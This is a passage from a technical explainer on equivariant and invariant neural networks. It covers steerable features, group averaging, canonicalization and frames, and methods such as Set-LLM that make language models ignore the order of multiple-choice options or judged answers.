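*Tensor field networks* (2018) sorts these features by a rotation order l = 0, 1, 2, .... A feature of order l consists of 2l + 1 numbers. Order 0 is a single number that rotations do not change, such as an energy. Order 1 is an ordinary vector with three components. Order 2 has five components and can describe, for example, how a cloud of charge stretches along different axes. A rotation R multiplies a feature of order l by a matrix D^l(R), which for vectors is R itself.

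The network obtains its first features of each order from spherical harmonics, fixed functions Y^l that convert a direction r into 2l + 1 numbers in such a way that

Y^l(R·r) = D^l(R)·Y^l(r).

For l = 1 the result is just the direction, up to scale.

To satisfy the condition, a linear layer can mix only features of the same order, and it must use one coefficient for each pair of input and output features, applied to all of their components. For a layer from ten vectors to ten vectors, this reduces the number of weights from 30 × 30 = 900 to 10 × 10 = 100. Only features of order 0 can have a bias, because zero is the only vector that stays the same under every rotation.

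Linear layers alone never let a vector influence a scalar. For that the network multiplies features, using an operation known as the tensor product. Two vectors v and w have nine products of components, v_i·w_j. A rotation mixes the nine numbers, but they can be sorted into parts that rotate separately:

- the dot product, one number of order 0;
- the cross product, three numbers of order 1;
- the rest of the symmetric part, five numbers of order 2.

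In general, multiplying features of orders l₁ and l₂ gives one feature of every order from |l₁ − l₂| to l₁ + l₂. The Clebsch–Gordan coefficients, a fixed table of numbers, are the weights for combining the products of the components into each of these features.

To update an atom, the network multiplies each neighbour's features by the spherical harmonics of the direction to that neighbour and by a learned function of the distance. It then groups the products by rotation order and adds them up over all neighbours. The distance is invariant, the features and harmonics rotate by known matrices, and the sum is the same however the neighbours are listed. The proof holds for any form of the learned function.

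### Which nonlinearities are allowed

A stack of linear layers is equivalent to one linear layer, so a network also needs nonlinear functions between them. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. It is safe in a Deep Sets layer or a group convolution, where a transformation only moves numbers to new places, because applying the same function to every number gives the same result before or after the move.

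ReLU is not equivariant to rotations of a vector, because a rotation changes the components themselves. Lippmann and Hamprecht give an example in the plane. A half-turn takes (1, 1) to (−1, −1), which ReLU maps to (0, 0). Applying ReLU first leaves (1, 1) unchanged, and the half-turn then gives (−1, −1).

Any function is allowed on features of order 0. For the others, a common solution is a gate. The network computes an ordinary number s, applies a nonlinear function σ to it and multiplies the whole vector by the result. Since σ(s) does not change under rotation,

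σ(s)·(R·v) = R·(σ(s)·v).

Normalization layers, which keep the numbers in a network within a convenient range, must also preserve the guarantee. They can rescale vectors by a typical length, but they cannot standardize each component separately. Adding a standard activation or normalization layer to a steerable network can therefore break the guarantee without producing an error message.

### What an equivariant network cannot compute

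Equivariance rules out some outputs even when the chosen symmetry is correct for the task. If a transformation h leaves the input unchanged, then f(x) = f(h·x) = h·f(x), so h must leave the output unchanged too. For example, a permutation-equivariant network always gives two identical items in a set the same score. This is usually desirable for physical predictions, but it means the network cannot pick one of two identical items without an extra input that breaks the tie.

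Apart from these exclusions, a designer would like the architecture to be universal, meaning that large enough versions of it can approximate every continuous function with the required symmetry. *On Learning Sets of Symmetric Elements* cites earlier proofs of universality for networks of Deep Sets layers, both invariant and equivariant. *On the Universality of Rotation Equivariant Point Cloud Networks* (2020) proved it for tensor field networks, which combine rotations, shifts and reorderings. Very general theorems also cover networks with one hidden layer, but the size of that layer must grow with the group, and the group of reorderings of 100 items has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ elements.

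Telling inputs apart is necessary for universality but not sufficient, as Pacini, Santin and colleagues (2025) show in *On Universality Classes of Equivariant Networks*. One of their examples is a network that processes each item separately and adds up the results, so that for two items

f(x₁, x₂) = q(x₁) + q(x₂).

For any two different sets, some choice of q gives different totals. But every function f that sums q over its inputs satisfies f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) = f(0, 1) + f(1, 0). The product x₁·x₂ does not, since the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. Whatever q the network learns, its output differs from the product by at least 0.25 on at least one of those four inputs.

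A small addition fixes this. The network can compute two totals, s₁ = x₁ + x₂ and s₂ = x₁² + x₂², and pass them to an ordinary network with no constraint. The product is then (s₁² − s₂)/2. In *On Universality of Deep Equivariant Networks*, Pacini, Petrache and colleagues (2025) prove that, in general, adding an ordinary network after the invariant layer makes the whole universal, except that it still cannot separate inputs that the earlier layers map to the same output. The addition would therefore not help distance-only networks distinguish the members of Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti's pairs.

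For equivariant outputs, their theorem has to treat each output separately. A network that processes each item on its own can distinguish all inputs by returning them unchanged, but its first output can never depend on the second item, however many layers it has. With suitable layers, enough depth gives universality, up to what each output can distinguish. The theorems cover finite groups whose transformations rearrange numbers, so they do not apply to steerable features. They also do not establish how large a network has to be or whether training will find the right weights.

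### Extra operations per weight

Constraining a layer reduces its weights more than its arithmetic, because the network uses each remaining weight many times. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) give training figures in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* An ordinary transformer, the architecture behind most language models, needs about 6 operations per weight for each token, or unit of input. Their equivariant model, the Geometric Algebra Transformer, stores geometric information in multivectors, which are blocks of 16 numbers that can represent positions, directions, rotations and shifts. A linear map from one block to another uses 16² = 256 multiplications but has only 9 free weights. A model that used only multivectors would therefore need 6 × 256/9, or about 171, operations per weight for each token.

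The version they trained needs about 61, because it also has many ordinary invariant features, which take no more computation than in a standard transformer. The model also reduces computation in attention, the step in which every token takes a weighted average over the others. It uses an equivariant form of standard dot-product attention, so it can run on FlashAttention, a fast implementation written for ordinary transformers.

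The tensor product is the most computationally intensive step in steerable networks. If a network keeps all orders up to L, the number of ways to combine two orders into a third grows as L³, and the computation for each combination also grows as L³. The total computation grows as L⁶, so doubling L multiplies it by about 64.

eSEN, a recent interatomic potential that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested, avoids most of this cost. For each pair of neighbouring atoms, it rotates the features so that the line between the atoms lies along a fixed axis. Nearly all the spherical harmonics of that direction are then zero, and most of the products disappear. The network can apply plain linear layers without any Clebsch–Gordan coefficients and then rotate the result back. The alignment leaves one angle undetermined, the turn about the axis itself, so the linear layers still have to be equivariant to that turn.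 Lippmann and Hamprecht put the cost of this method at L³, which means that doubling L multiplies it by 8.

Operation counts understate the difference in practice. Equivariant models tend to run many small operations, which makes poor use of graphics processors. Brehmer and colleagues found that two models with the same operation count could differ by up to a factor of ten in training time.

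## Making an ordinary network invariant by averaging or standardizing inputs

Constraining every layer means designing and training a new network. An engineer who already has a good unconstrained network can instead keep it and build the symmetry into the surrounding code. The code can run the network on every transformed version of the input and average the outputs, or convert the input to a standard version and run the network once. Either way, the invariance can be exact for every setting of the weights, as it is with constrained layers. Averaging requires extra computation, and standardizing can cause sudden jumps in the output.

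### Averaging over the whole group

Let f be any network and G a finite group with |G| transformations. Group averaging replaces f with

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g f(g·x).

To prove that f̄ is invariant, transform the input by h and write k for the combined transformation g·h:

f̄(h·x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g f(g·h·x) = (1/|G|) Σ_k f(k·x) = f̄(x).

The middle step holds because g·h runs through the whole group exactly once as g does, so the network receives the same inputs in a different order. If the output should transform with the input, the code undoes the transformation on each output before averaging, which gives (1/|G|) Σ_g g⁻¹·f(g·x). The same substitution proves that this average is equivariant.

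For the thermometer model with weights 0.503 and 0.497, averaging the outputs for the two input orders gives exactly 0.5·(a + b). Averaging leaves an already invariant network unchanged, so the architecture can still express every invariant function it could before.

The network must run once for each transformation. That means 4 passes for the quarter-turns of an image, 24 for the orderings of four answer options (whether the code averages a language model's scores or takes a majority vote), and 3,628,800 for the orderings of ten items. For continuous rotations, the sum becomes an integral, which a program can usually only approximate. Averaging over a random sample of transformations takes fewer passes, but the invariance is no longer exact because x and h·x then lead to different sets of inputs.

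### What averaging does to the error

Under two assumptions, averaging can only make a network more accurate. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, calculated the gain. They assume that the correct answer is Y = f*(X) + noise, where f* is invariant and the noise has mean zero and does not depend on X. They also assume that the distribution of inputs is invariant, so X and g·X are equally likely. Now split the network into its average and a remainder:

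f = f̄ + r.

The remainder r averages to zero over every orbit. Write s = f* − f̄, which is invariant because both of its parts are. Expanding the squared errors gives

E[(Y − f)²] − E[(Y − f̄)²] = E[r²] − 2·E[s·r].

The last term is zero. Because X and g·X have the same distribution and s is invariant,

E[s(X)·r(X)] = E[s(g·X)·r(g·X)] = E[s(X)·r(g·X)].

This is true for every g, so we can average the right-hand side over the group, which makes r average to zero. Averaging f therefore lowers the mean squared error by exactly E[r²], which is never negative. Geometrically, f̄ is the orthogonal projection of f onto the invariant functions, so it is the invariant function closest to f in mean square, and r is the perpendicular part that the projection removes.

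Averaging can reduce the error only slightly. For the thermometers, r = 0.003·(a − b), so if the readings typically differ by 2 degrees, averaging lowers the mean squared error by 0.000036. It also removes the 6-degree gap that appeared when one sensor failed, but the mean squared error on normal readings doesn't include that improvement.

For linear regression, Elesedy and Zaidi give the expected gain as a formula. With d independent, normally distributed inputs and n > d + 1 training examples, it is

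σ²·dim A / (n − d − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the noise and dim A is the number of independent directions in the space of weights that averaging sets to zero. With 10 inputs and 31 examples, symmetry under all reorderings has dim A = 9 and saves 0.45·σ². Symmetry under a change of sign in one input has dim A = 1 and saves 0.05·σ².

The alignment tests on standard datasets showed that the assumption about the inputs often fails. Suppose a classifier trained on upright photographs gives the correct label a score of 0.9 on an upright photograph and 0.2 on each of the other three quarter-turns. Averaging lowers the score to 0.375, which makes the classifier worse if users only send upright photographs. *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses of averaging, along with the difficulty of computing the average for continuous groups.

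### Converting each input to a standard version

Canonicalization needs only one pass through the network. It picks one representative c(x) from the orbit of each input x and runs the network f on that. Every input in an orbit has the same representative, so the output f(c(x)) is invariant. To make the network ignore the order of a list of numbers, c can sort the list, which turns both (5, 3, 4) and (4, 3, 5) into (3, 4, 5). To make it ignore shifts in space, c can move the centre of the shape to the origin.

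If the output should transform with the input, the code records how it transformed the input and reverses that on the output. This can fail when the input is itself symmetric. Sorting (3, 5, 3) puts the two 3s in first and second place, and an unconstrained network may score those places differently. An equivariant function has to give identical items the same score. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) explains that no equivariant rule can choose a single transformation for such inputs, and uses a weaker definition that requires full equivariance only for inputs without symmetries.

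For a shape made of points, a common standard orientation comes from its principal axes:

1. Move the centre of the points to the origin.
2. Compute the covariance matrix, Σ x_i·x_iᵀ.
3. Find its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions, and its eigenvalues, which measure how far the points spread along each direction.
4. Turn the shape so that these directions, in order of spread, lie along the coordinate axes.

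The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so in three dimensions this procedure leaves 2³ = 8 candidate orientations, or 4 if mirror images are excluded. Canonicalization needs a further rule to choose one of them. *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design* (Puny, Atzmon and colleagues, 2021) instead averages over all of them.

Their general method, frame averaging, chooses a small set of transformations F(x) for each input, called a frame, and averages f(g·x) over the g in F(x). The result is invariant if the frame adjusts to a transformed input in the right way:

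F(h·x) = {g·h⁻¹ : g in F(x)}.

The network then receives the same inputs as before, since g·h⁻¹·h·x = g·x. Taking the whole group as the frame gives group averaging, and a frame with one element is a canonicalization. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats frames in general as a form of canonicalization and uses this view to design better frames for eigenvectors.

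Puny and colleagues tested frame averaging on the task of finding the direction perpendicular to the surface at each point of an engineering design. An ordinary network called DGCNN, trained on 10,000 designs in their original orientation, had an error of 0.070 on that orientation and 0.193 on random ones. Training on random orientations reduced the error on random ones to 0.121. The same network with frame averaging had errors between 0.067 and 0.071 in all these settings.

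A proof of invariance must cover the standardizing step as well as the network. Sorting is easy to check, but some systems instead train a second network to estimate the input's orientation, and the guarantee then depends on that network. If its architecture is equivariant, the whole system is too. *SAVLA* (2026), a paper on robot control, points out that when the second network has only learned to estimate orientations, its errors pass directly into the prediction.

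### When the standard version jumps

A flat cross consists of two red points at (±1.001, 0) and two blue points at (0, ±1). The code rotates every shape so that its direction of greatest spread is horizontal. The spread is 2 × 1.001² ≈ 2.004 along the red arm and 2 along the blue arm, so the code makes the red arm horizontal.

If each red point moves inwards by 0.002, to (±0.999, 0), the red spread falls to about 1.996, the blue arm becomes the longer one, and the code turns the cross by 90 degrees. If the network returns 4 for a cross with a horizontal red arm and 7 for one with a horizontal blue arm, the output jumps from 4 to 7, although no point has moved by more than 0.002. The invariance guarantee still holds, since each cross gets the same answer in every orientation. Averaging over the signs of the axes does not remove the jump, because flipping an axis leaves the cross unchanged.

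Such a jump is serious for an interatomic potential, because the energy has no gradient at that point and so gives no force. Rounding can also undermine the guarantee of invariance. If the two spreads are almost equal, a rounding error in a rotated copy can change which axis is chosen, and the network then gives different outputs for two versions of the same shape.

How often this happens depends on the data. Puny and colleagues checked 3,000 simulated particle systems and found that the gap between neighbouring eigenvalues never fell much below 1% of the average gap. Real molecules can be more symmetric than random particles. Methane has four hydrogen atoms at the corners of a tetrahedron, so all three of its eigenvalues are equal, and even the slightest vibration determines the direction of its principal axes.

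### Why a better rule cannot always fix it

For many groups, every canonicalization has jumps of this kind. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, first show that f(c(x)) is continuous for every continuous network f if and only if c is continuous. They then prove that no continuous c exists for

- reorderings of two or more points that have two or more coordinates each;
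- rotations of n points in d dimensions, if n ≥ d ≥ 2;
- rotations and reflections together, if n > d.

Shifts in space are harmless, and so are reorderings of single numbers, for which sorting is continuous.

One of Dym and colleagues' simpler cases shows how such a proof can work. The group is all shifts of the number line by a whole number, so a canonicalization c must send each t to t plus some whole number. If c is continuous, then c(t) − t is a continuous function that takes only whole-number values, so it is a constant k. But then c(t + 1) = t + 1 + k, which differs from c(t) = t + k, so c is not invariant. For rotations, they reach a similar contradiction using topology.

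Jegelka and Tahmasebi give an example for reorderings. Sorting the points (5, 1), (3, 7) and (3, 8) by their first coordinate, with ties broken by the second, gives (3, 7), (3, 8), (5, 1). If the 3 in (3, 7) becomes 3.01, the first two points swap places, and the network's first two inputs jump from (3, 7) and (3, 8) to (3, 8) and (3.01, 7).

Small frames have the same problem. For reorderings of points with at least two coordinates, Dym and colleagues prove that the only frame that always preserves continuity is the full set of n! orders. To preserve continuity, the frame must stay the same as the points move, and the points can move smoothly into any other order without coinciding. The frame must therefore be the same for x and h·x, and only the whole group satisfies both this condition and the rule for F(h·x). For rotations in the plane, no finite frame always preserves continuity.

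These theorems concern wrappers that must work for every continuous network. They do not apply to constrained layers such as those of Deep Sets, which are continuous and exactly invariant.

Dym and colleagues propose giving the transformations unequal weights that fade out before a jump can occur. For rotations in the plane, the code rotates the shape to put each point in turn on the positive horizontal axis, runs the network each time and takes a weighted average of the outputs. A point near the centre, whose direction is unstable, gets a weight of zero. For the cross, two of the four runs have the red arm horizontal and two have the blue arm horizontal, all with nearly equal weights. The output is therefore about 5.5 before and after the red points move.

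To handle reorderings, the code sorts the points along several fixed directions and weights each resulting order by the smallest gap between points along that direction. An order that would change if the points moved slightly therefore gets almost no weight. If no two points coincide, (n − 1)·d directions are enough, which is 198 for 100 points in the plane.

Dym and colleagues tested sorting and weighted frames on handwritten digits, each converted to 100 points in random order. An ordinary network recognized 25.5% of the digits, and sorting the points by one coordinate raised this to 85.6%. Two kinds of weighted frame reached 88.4% and 88.7% with 25 randomly drawn orders per digit, but only about 75% with one. Because the orders were drawn at random, the weighted-frame models were only approximately invariant.

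*Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) proposes a different remedy, in which the standard version depends on the network as well as the input. For example, a classifier can score each class on the version of the input that gives it the highest score. The highest score over an orbit changes continuously with the input, even when the version that achieves it changes abruptly. However, the code has to search the orbit for that version, and if the group is large, a search that misses it would break exact invariance.

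### The price of exactness

Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, calculated how many passes a wrapper needs if it applies the same list of transformations to every input. Such a wrapper computes

f_ω(x) = Σ_g ω(g)·f(g·x),

with fixed weights ω(g) that add up to 1. The number of passes is the number of nonzero weights.

The wrapper needs all |G| passes to make every function in a rich enough class exactly invariant. Suppose an input x has no symmetry of its own, and f is 1 at x and 0 at every other transformed version of x. Then f_ω(g⁻¹·x) = ω(g), so the result is invariant only if all the weights are equal. Tahmasebi and Weber prove this for much smoother functions. They assume that every transformation except the identity changes the value of at least one function in a starting class, and then add products of up to K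 of those functions. For reorderings of ten numbers, starting from linear functions, K = 54 is enough.

For approximate symmetry, they require the wrapper to shrink the mean squared change under a random transformation by a factor ε:

E|f_ω(X) − f_ω(g·X)|² ≤ ε·E|f(X) − f(g·X)|².

The expectation is over both g and the inputs X, whose distribution must again be invariant. The proof shows that there is one list of about (8/3)·(ln|G| + 0.7)/ε transformations that achieves this for every function in the class. With ε = 0.01, the orderings of ten items need about 4,200 passes instead of 3,628,800, and those of twenty items need about 11,500 instead of 2.4 × 10¹⁸. For the four quarter-turns, the formula gives more than four passes, so it saves nothing.

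This bounds the average departure from symmetry, but the largest departure can still be as big as before. For example, if f is 1 on the 4,200 orders of x that the list produces and 0 on all others, the wrapper returns 1 for x and nearly 0 for most reorderings of x. Tahmasebi and Weber show that a bound for all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, even at a single input, can again require a list about as large as the group. The logarithmic figure is therefore not enough for a guarantee that covers every input.

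The lower bound of |G| passes applies only when the list of transformations is fixed in advance. Sorting achieves exact invariance in one pass because the transformation it applies depends on the input.

### When to wrap and when to constrain

The table compares the options for one task, making a network ignore the order of 100 points in the plane.

| Method | Passes through the network | Exactly invariant | Continuous |
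|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all orders | about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ | yes | yes |
| Fixed list of orders, ε = 0.01 | about 97,000 | no | yes |
| Weighted frame, computed in full | up to 198 | yes | yes, if no two points coincide |
| Sorting by the first coordinate | 1 | yes | no |
| Deep Sets layers | 1 | yes | yes |

Constrained layers are the clear choice here, and experiments support this. In *When and How to Canonize*, Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues (2026) classified the 3D shapes of ModelNet40 from lists of points. An ordinary network reached 44.1% accuracy, or 69.2% with points sorted by coordinate. Sorting along a Hilbert curve, a winding path on which neighboring points are also close in space, gave 74.2%, and a Deep Sets network reached 75.5%. Another task was to identify a digit from the weights of a small network that stored its image. Canonicalization raised accuracy from 16.3% to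 31.1%, but a network with constrained layers reached 86.7%.

They attribute this to standardizing rules with jumps, which can send similar inputs to very different standard versions that the network then has to learn separately. They prove that the error bounds for canonicalized models lie between those for unconstrained models and those for invariant or averaged ones. These bounds are upper limits and may be loose, so the proof alone does not show which method is more accurate in practice.

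For a small group, few methods improve on averaging, which is exact and continuous and needs no new training. On rotated digits with four quarter-turns, Sverdlov and colleagues measured 97.3% accuracy for averaging, 96.5% for a learned canonicalization and 94.7% for the ordinary network. Before averaging, an engineer should still check that the network handles all the transformed inputs.

Wrapping may be the only option for a large pretrained model. *SAVLA* calls it impractical to make a network with billions of weights equivariant throughout. Its robot controller standardizes the camera image before passing it to a frozen pretrained model, and uses constrained layers only in the smaller part that produces the movements.

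Engineers can also use different methods for different symmetries. The principal axes of a shape do not depend on the order of its points, so Puny and colleagues could put a frame for rotations around a network whose layers already handle reordering. They proved that the result has both symmetries. If the output must also vary smoothly, as an energy must, engineers should replace the principal axes with a weighted frame or constrain the layers for rotations as well.

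## Making a language model ignore the order of its options

The order of the options in a multiple-choice question should not affect which one a language model picks. But the model processes the question and its options as one sequence of text, and its choice often changes when someone rearranges the options. Engineers can build in invariance to option order by changing the two parts of the model that carry information about order.

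### How much the order matters

The problem is most serious when a language model acts as a judge and picks the better of two answers. Developers use such judges to rank models and to train new ones. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, showed three judges 1,120 pairs of answers, each in both orders. Llama3-8B-Instruct gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of the pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on 25.3%. These figures include pairs on which the judge preferred one answer in one order and called a tie in the other, so outright reversals may be less common.

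Stronger judges are more consistent, but they also have trouble with close comparisons. Gemini-2.5-Pro was inconsistent on 7% of pairs when the answers came from six models of very different ability, and on 25% when they all came from the same model. GPT-5-Chat was inconsistent on 14% and 44%. Human judgments were inconsistent on 15% and 33%, but different people judged the two orders, so those figures also include ordinary disagreement between people.

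In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including frontier models from early 2026, with built-in reasoning switched off. For 16 of them, they measured how often swapping the answers changed the verdict. The median was 9% on MT-Bench, where the correct verdict is a human preference, and 17% on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively right. They also measured position bias, which is how far the first answer's share of wins is from one half when every pair appears in both orders. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, with GPT-5.4 at 0.083.

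A low position bias does not mean individual verdicts are stable, because changes in favour of the first answer can cancel changes in favour of the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias in this study, yet it was inconsistent on a quarter of the hard pairs that Feng and colleagues used. Asking a judge the same question again does not reveal sensitivity to order either. Qwen 3 8B had the worst position bias, but its verdicts hardly changed when it judged the same items again.

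Models show a similar pattern on multiple-choice exams. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct option to each of the four positions in turn on MMLU, an exam with 57 subjects. When the models answered directly, their accuracy varied with the position by 3.6 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 15.3 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. Asking DeepSeek-V4 to reason step by step reduced its variation to 1.5 points. Li and colleagues call thinking models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, "nearly immune to position bias". But the bias was often worse outside English. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points in Chinese, even with step-by-step reasoning.

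### Where the order enters

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token i as a list of numbers x_i. In an attention layer, every token takes a weighted average over other tokens:

new x_i = Σ_j A_ij·V·x_j, with A_ij = M_ij·exp(z_ij) / Σ_k M_ik·exp(z_ik).

The matrix V holds learned weights, and z_ij is a score that the layer computes from x_i and x_j. The mask M_ij is 1 if token i may use information from token j, and 0 otherwise. Since a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, attention with no restrictions would ignore word order. Language models need word order, and they get it in two ways.

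The first is position encoding, which changes each token's numbers, or the scores, according to the token's place in the text. Swapping two options gives their tokens different positions and so changes the result. The second is the causal mask, which sets M_ij to 0 whenever token j comes after token i. Models that generate text one token at a time use this mask so that no token depends on later ones. The second option in a list can therefore draw on the first, but not the reverse.

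Removing the position encoding is not enough, because a model can reconstruct the order of its input from the causal mask alone, according to a proof cited in *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025). In *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026) tested the effects of position encoding and the mask separately in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text. On 75 four-option questions, the unmodified model gave the same answer in all 24 orders 49% of the time. Fixing each option's position according to its content lowered this to 20%, and fixing only the mask lowered it to 27%. Doing both raised it to 96%.

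The causal mask also limits what a model can learn to do for itself. A model could ignore the order of a list by first sorting it into a standard order. Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025), in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, studied this in a simplified decoder-only transformer, the type of network with a causal mask that most language models use. They proved that no such model, whatever its weights or number of layers, can restore every scrambled list, even when given an exact description of the scrambling. Unscrambling always moves at least one item to an earlier position, and the mask stops information from moving to earlier positions.

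Two layers are enough if the mask is removed, or if the mask stays but blank "scratch" tokens follow the list, because those tokens can attend to the whole list. Alur and colleagues conjecture that written reasoning helps language models partly by providing this kind of working space. That would fit the low position bias of thinking models.

The theorem leaves open whether ordinary language models can be invariant to order. It covers only one way to achieve invariance, which is to restore a standard order, and its simplified network has attention layers but none of the other layers of a real model.

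### Set-LLM's four changes

Egressy and Stühmer modify a pretrained language model so that its attention layers respect the symmetry. Suppose each word is one token and the prompt is "Which claim is true", followed by the options "dogs bark", "cats moo", "cows roar" and "lions meow" and then the word "Answer".

1. Remove the positions, by giving every token the position 0.
2. Remove the causal mask from the prompt, so that every token in it can draw on every other. The answer that the model writes still depends only on the prompt and on the words already written. The model now ignores the order of the options, but it ignores all other word order too.
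3. Add positions back, but restart the numbering at each option. The words "dogs", "cats", "cows" and "lions" all get position 4, and "bark", "moo", "roar" and "meow" all get position 5.
4. Block attention between different options.

Step 4 is necessary because the new numbering does not show which words belong together. For example, the original options and the list "dogs roar", "cats bark", "cows moo" and "lions meow" have the same four words at position 4 and the same four at position 5. After step 3, the model therefore cannot distinguish the two lists, even though the true claim is "dogs bark" in the first and "cows moo" in the second. In the original list, step 4 lets the numbers for "bark" depend on "dogs" but not on "cats", so they can reflect the pair "dogs bark".

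The table shows the finished arrangement.

| Words | Usual positions | Set-LLM positions | Can draw on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which claim is true | 0–3 | 0–3 | the whole prompt |
| dogs bark | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | all but the other options |
| cats moo | 6, 7 | 4, 5 | all but the other options |
| cows roar | 8, 9 | 4, 5 | all but the other options |
| lions meow | 10, 11 | 4, 5 | all but the other options |
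| Answer | 12 | 12 | the whole prompt |

The model can still compare the options because the words of the question attend to all of them, and in the next layer each option attends to the question.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof consists of checking that each attention layer is equivariant, as for any constrained layer. Let each row of the matrix X hold the numbers for one token, and let P be a permutation matrix that moves whole options and leaves all other tokens in place.

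- Reordering the options does not change any token's position number, so the new input is P·X.
- Tokens in the same option stay together, and tokens in different options stay apart. The mask therefore changes from M to P·M·Pᵀ.
- The scores depend only on the tokens' numbers, so the matrix of scores changes from Z to P·Z·Pᵀ. Together with the new mask, this changes the attention weights from A to P·A·Pᵀ.
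- The output of the layer is then (P·A·Pᵀ)·(P·X)·W = P·(A·X·W), because Pᵀ·P is the identity matrix. Here W holds the layer's learned weights.

Reordering the options thus reorders the layer's output in the same way. The model's other layers process each token separately, so they are equivariant too, and so is the whole stack. The model predicts its answer from the last token of the prompt, which P does not move, so the stack's output at that token is the same for every order of the options. The proof holds for all values of the weights but ignores rounding errors, which can matter in practice.

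### Accuracy and the comparison with voting

A pretrained model has never seen inputs in this form, so Egressy and Stühmer trained it further ("fine-tuned" it) on each task. They tested Gemma 2B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, with the answer options in all 24 orders. In the "worst order" column, a question counts as correct only if the model answered it correctly in every order.

| Model | Runs per question | Average over orders | Worst order |
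|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuned model | 1 | 55.2% | 23.7% |
| Step 1 only | 1 | 35.7% | 14.8% |
| Steps 1–2 | 1 | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| Steps 1–3 | 1 | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| Steps 1–4 (Set-LLM) | 1 | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Ordinary model with majority voting | 24 | 58.9% | 58.9% |

The ordinary model got more than half of the questions right on average, but for most of those questions, some order of the options led it to a wrong answer. Set-LLM removed this weakness and was slightly more accurate on average. It still got 42% of the questions wrong, regardless of the order.

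Majority voting runs the ordinary model on every order of the options and picks the most frequent answer. Here it was about one point more accurate than Set-LLM. But extra training on roughly 10,000 general instructions, which helps the model adjust to its new structure, raised Set-LLM's accuracy to 65.0%, while the same training left majority voting at about 60%.

Egressy and Stühmer repeated the comparison with five models on four sets of questions. Set-LLM beat the ordinary model's average accuracy in 18 of the 20 cases and its worst-order accuracy in all 20. It beat voting in 16 cases. The larger models were less sensitive to order, but the worst order still reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 83.0% to 64.5%. With that model, Set-LLM scored 84.1% and voting scored 85.3%.

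The main drawback of voting is the computation it requires. With k options it needs k! runs, so adding a fifth option raises the number from 24 to 120. With Gemma 2B, the ARC-Challenge evaluation took 8,621 seconds with voting, 365 with Set-LLM and 358 with the ordinary model. Rotating the options through k positions would need only k runs, but Egressy and Stühmer note that this does not guarantee the same answer for every order, since swapping two options can produce a different set of rotations.

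Voting methods also need a way to handle ties. Egressy and Stühmer break them at random, so two runs of the whole procedure can give different answers. Cheng and colleagues use a fixed rule that does not depend on the order. For a judge that compares two answers, voting needs only two runs and may be the simplest solution. But if swapping the answers reverses the verdict, the vote is tied, and the system must either report a tie or use the judge's confidence in each run to decide.

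### Changing the structure without retraining

McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues had already shown in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024) that a pretrained model can have this guarantee without further training. Their method, Set-Based Prompting, also gives all the options the same starting position and blocks attention between them. It keeps the causal mask within each option and in the rest of the text, which keeps the input closer to what the model saw in training. Because the question comes before the options, it cannot attend to them, so the model can combine information from the options only in the text that follows.

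With most models, accuracy stayed between the results for the better and worse of two orders. On a set of common-sense questions, the exception was Llama 3 8B Instruct. On MMLU, McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested some models on all 24 orders. The Llama 2 models scored within or above the middle half of the results for ordinary prompts, but Llama 3 scored as low as it did with its worst order. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for such losses: the model does less computation, it cannot use one option when processing another, and the input is unlike anything in training.

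Set-Based Prompting also works for other kinds of lists. When a model had to classify a financial statement after seeing four labelled examples, treating the examples as a set often gave better results than either of the two orders tested. When the model had to find a fact in one of ten documents, splitting the documents into a few groups worked better than treating all ten separately. The guarantee then covers only the order of the groups, because the documents within each group still have an order.

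Cheng and colleagues tested three models that read images and text. Imposing the structure without training lowered average accuracy by 2.6 to 6.4 points in five of six tests with text options and raised it by 1.7 points in the sixth. In all six, the models answered a larger share of questions correctly in every order of the options, so the change would help a user who needs answers that stay correct when the order changes.

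A little training recovered most of the lost accuracy. Cheng and colleagues trained the attention weights on about 1,600 questions so that the modified model's preferences among the options matched the original's. On one test, Qwen2.5-VL fell from 84.6% to 78.2% when they imposed the structure and returned to 82.6% after training. In all five tests where accuracy had fallen, the trained model ended within about two points of the original or above it. They trained on only one order per question, and the original model was sensitive to order, but this did not weaken the guarantee because it comes from the structure.

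Blocking attention between parts of the input is a poor choice when the model needs to relate them. Cheng and colleagues also wanted models to ignore whether the image or the question came first. Blocking attention between the two lowered average accuracy by 6.5 to 23.5 points. Allowing full attention in both directions also satisfies the proof's condition on the mask, so the invariance remains. With this change, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on one test rose from 56.5% to 79.9%.

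### Someone has to mark the options

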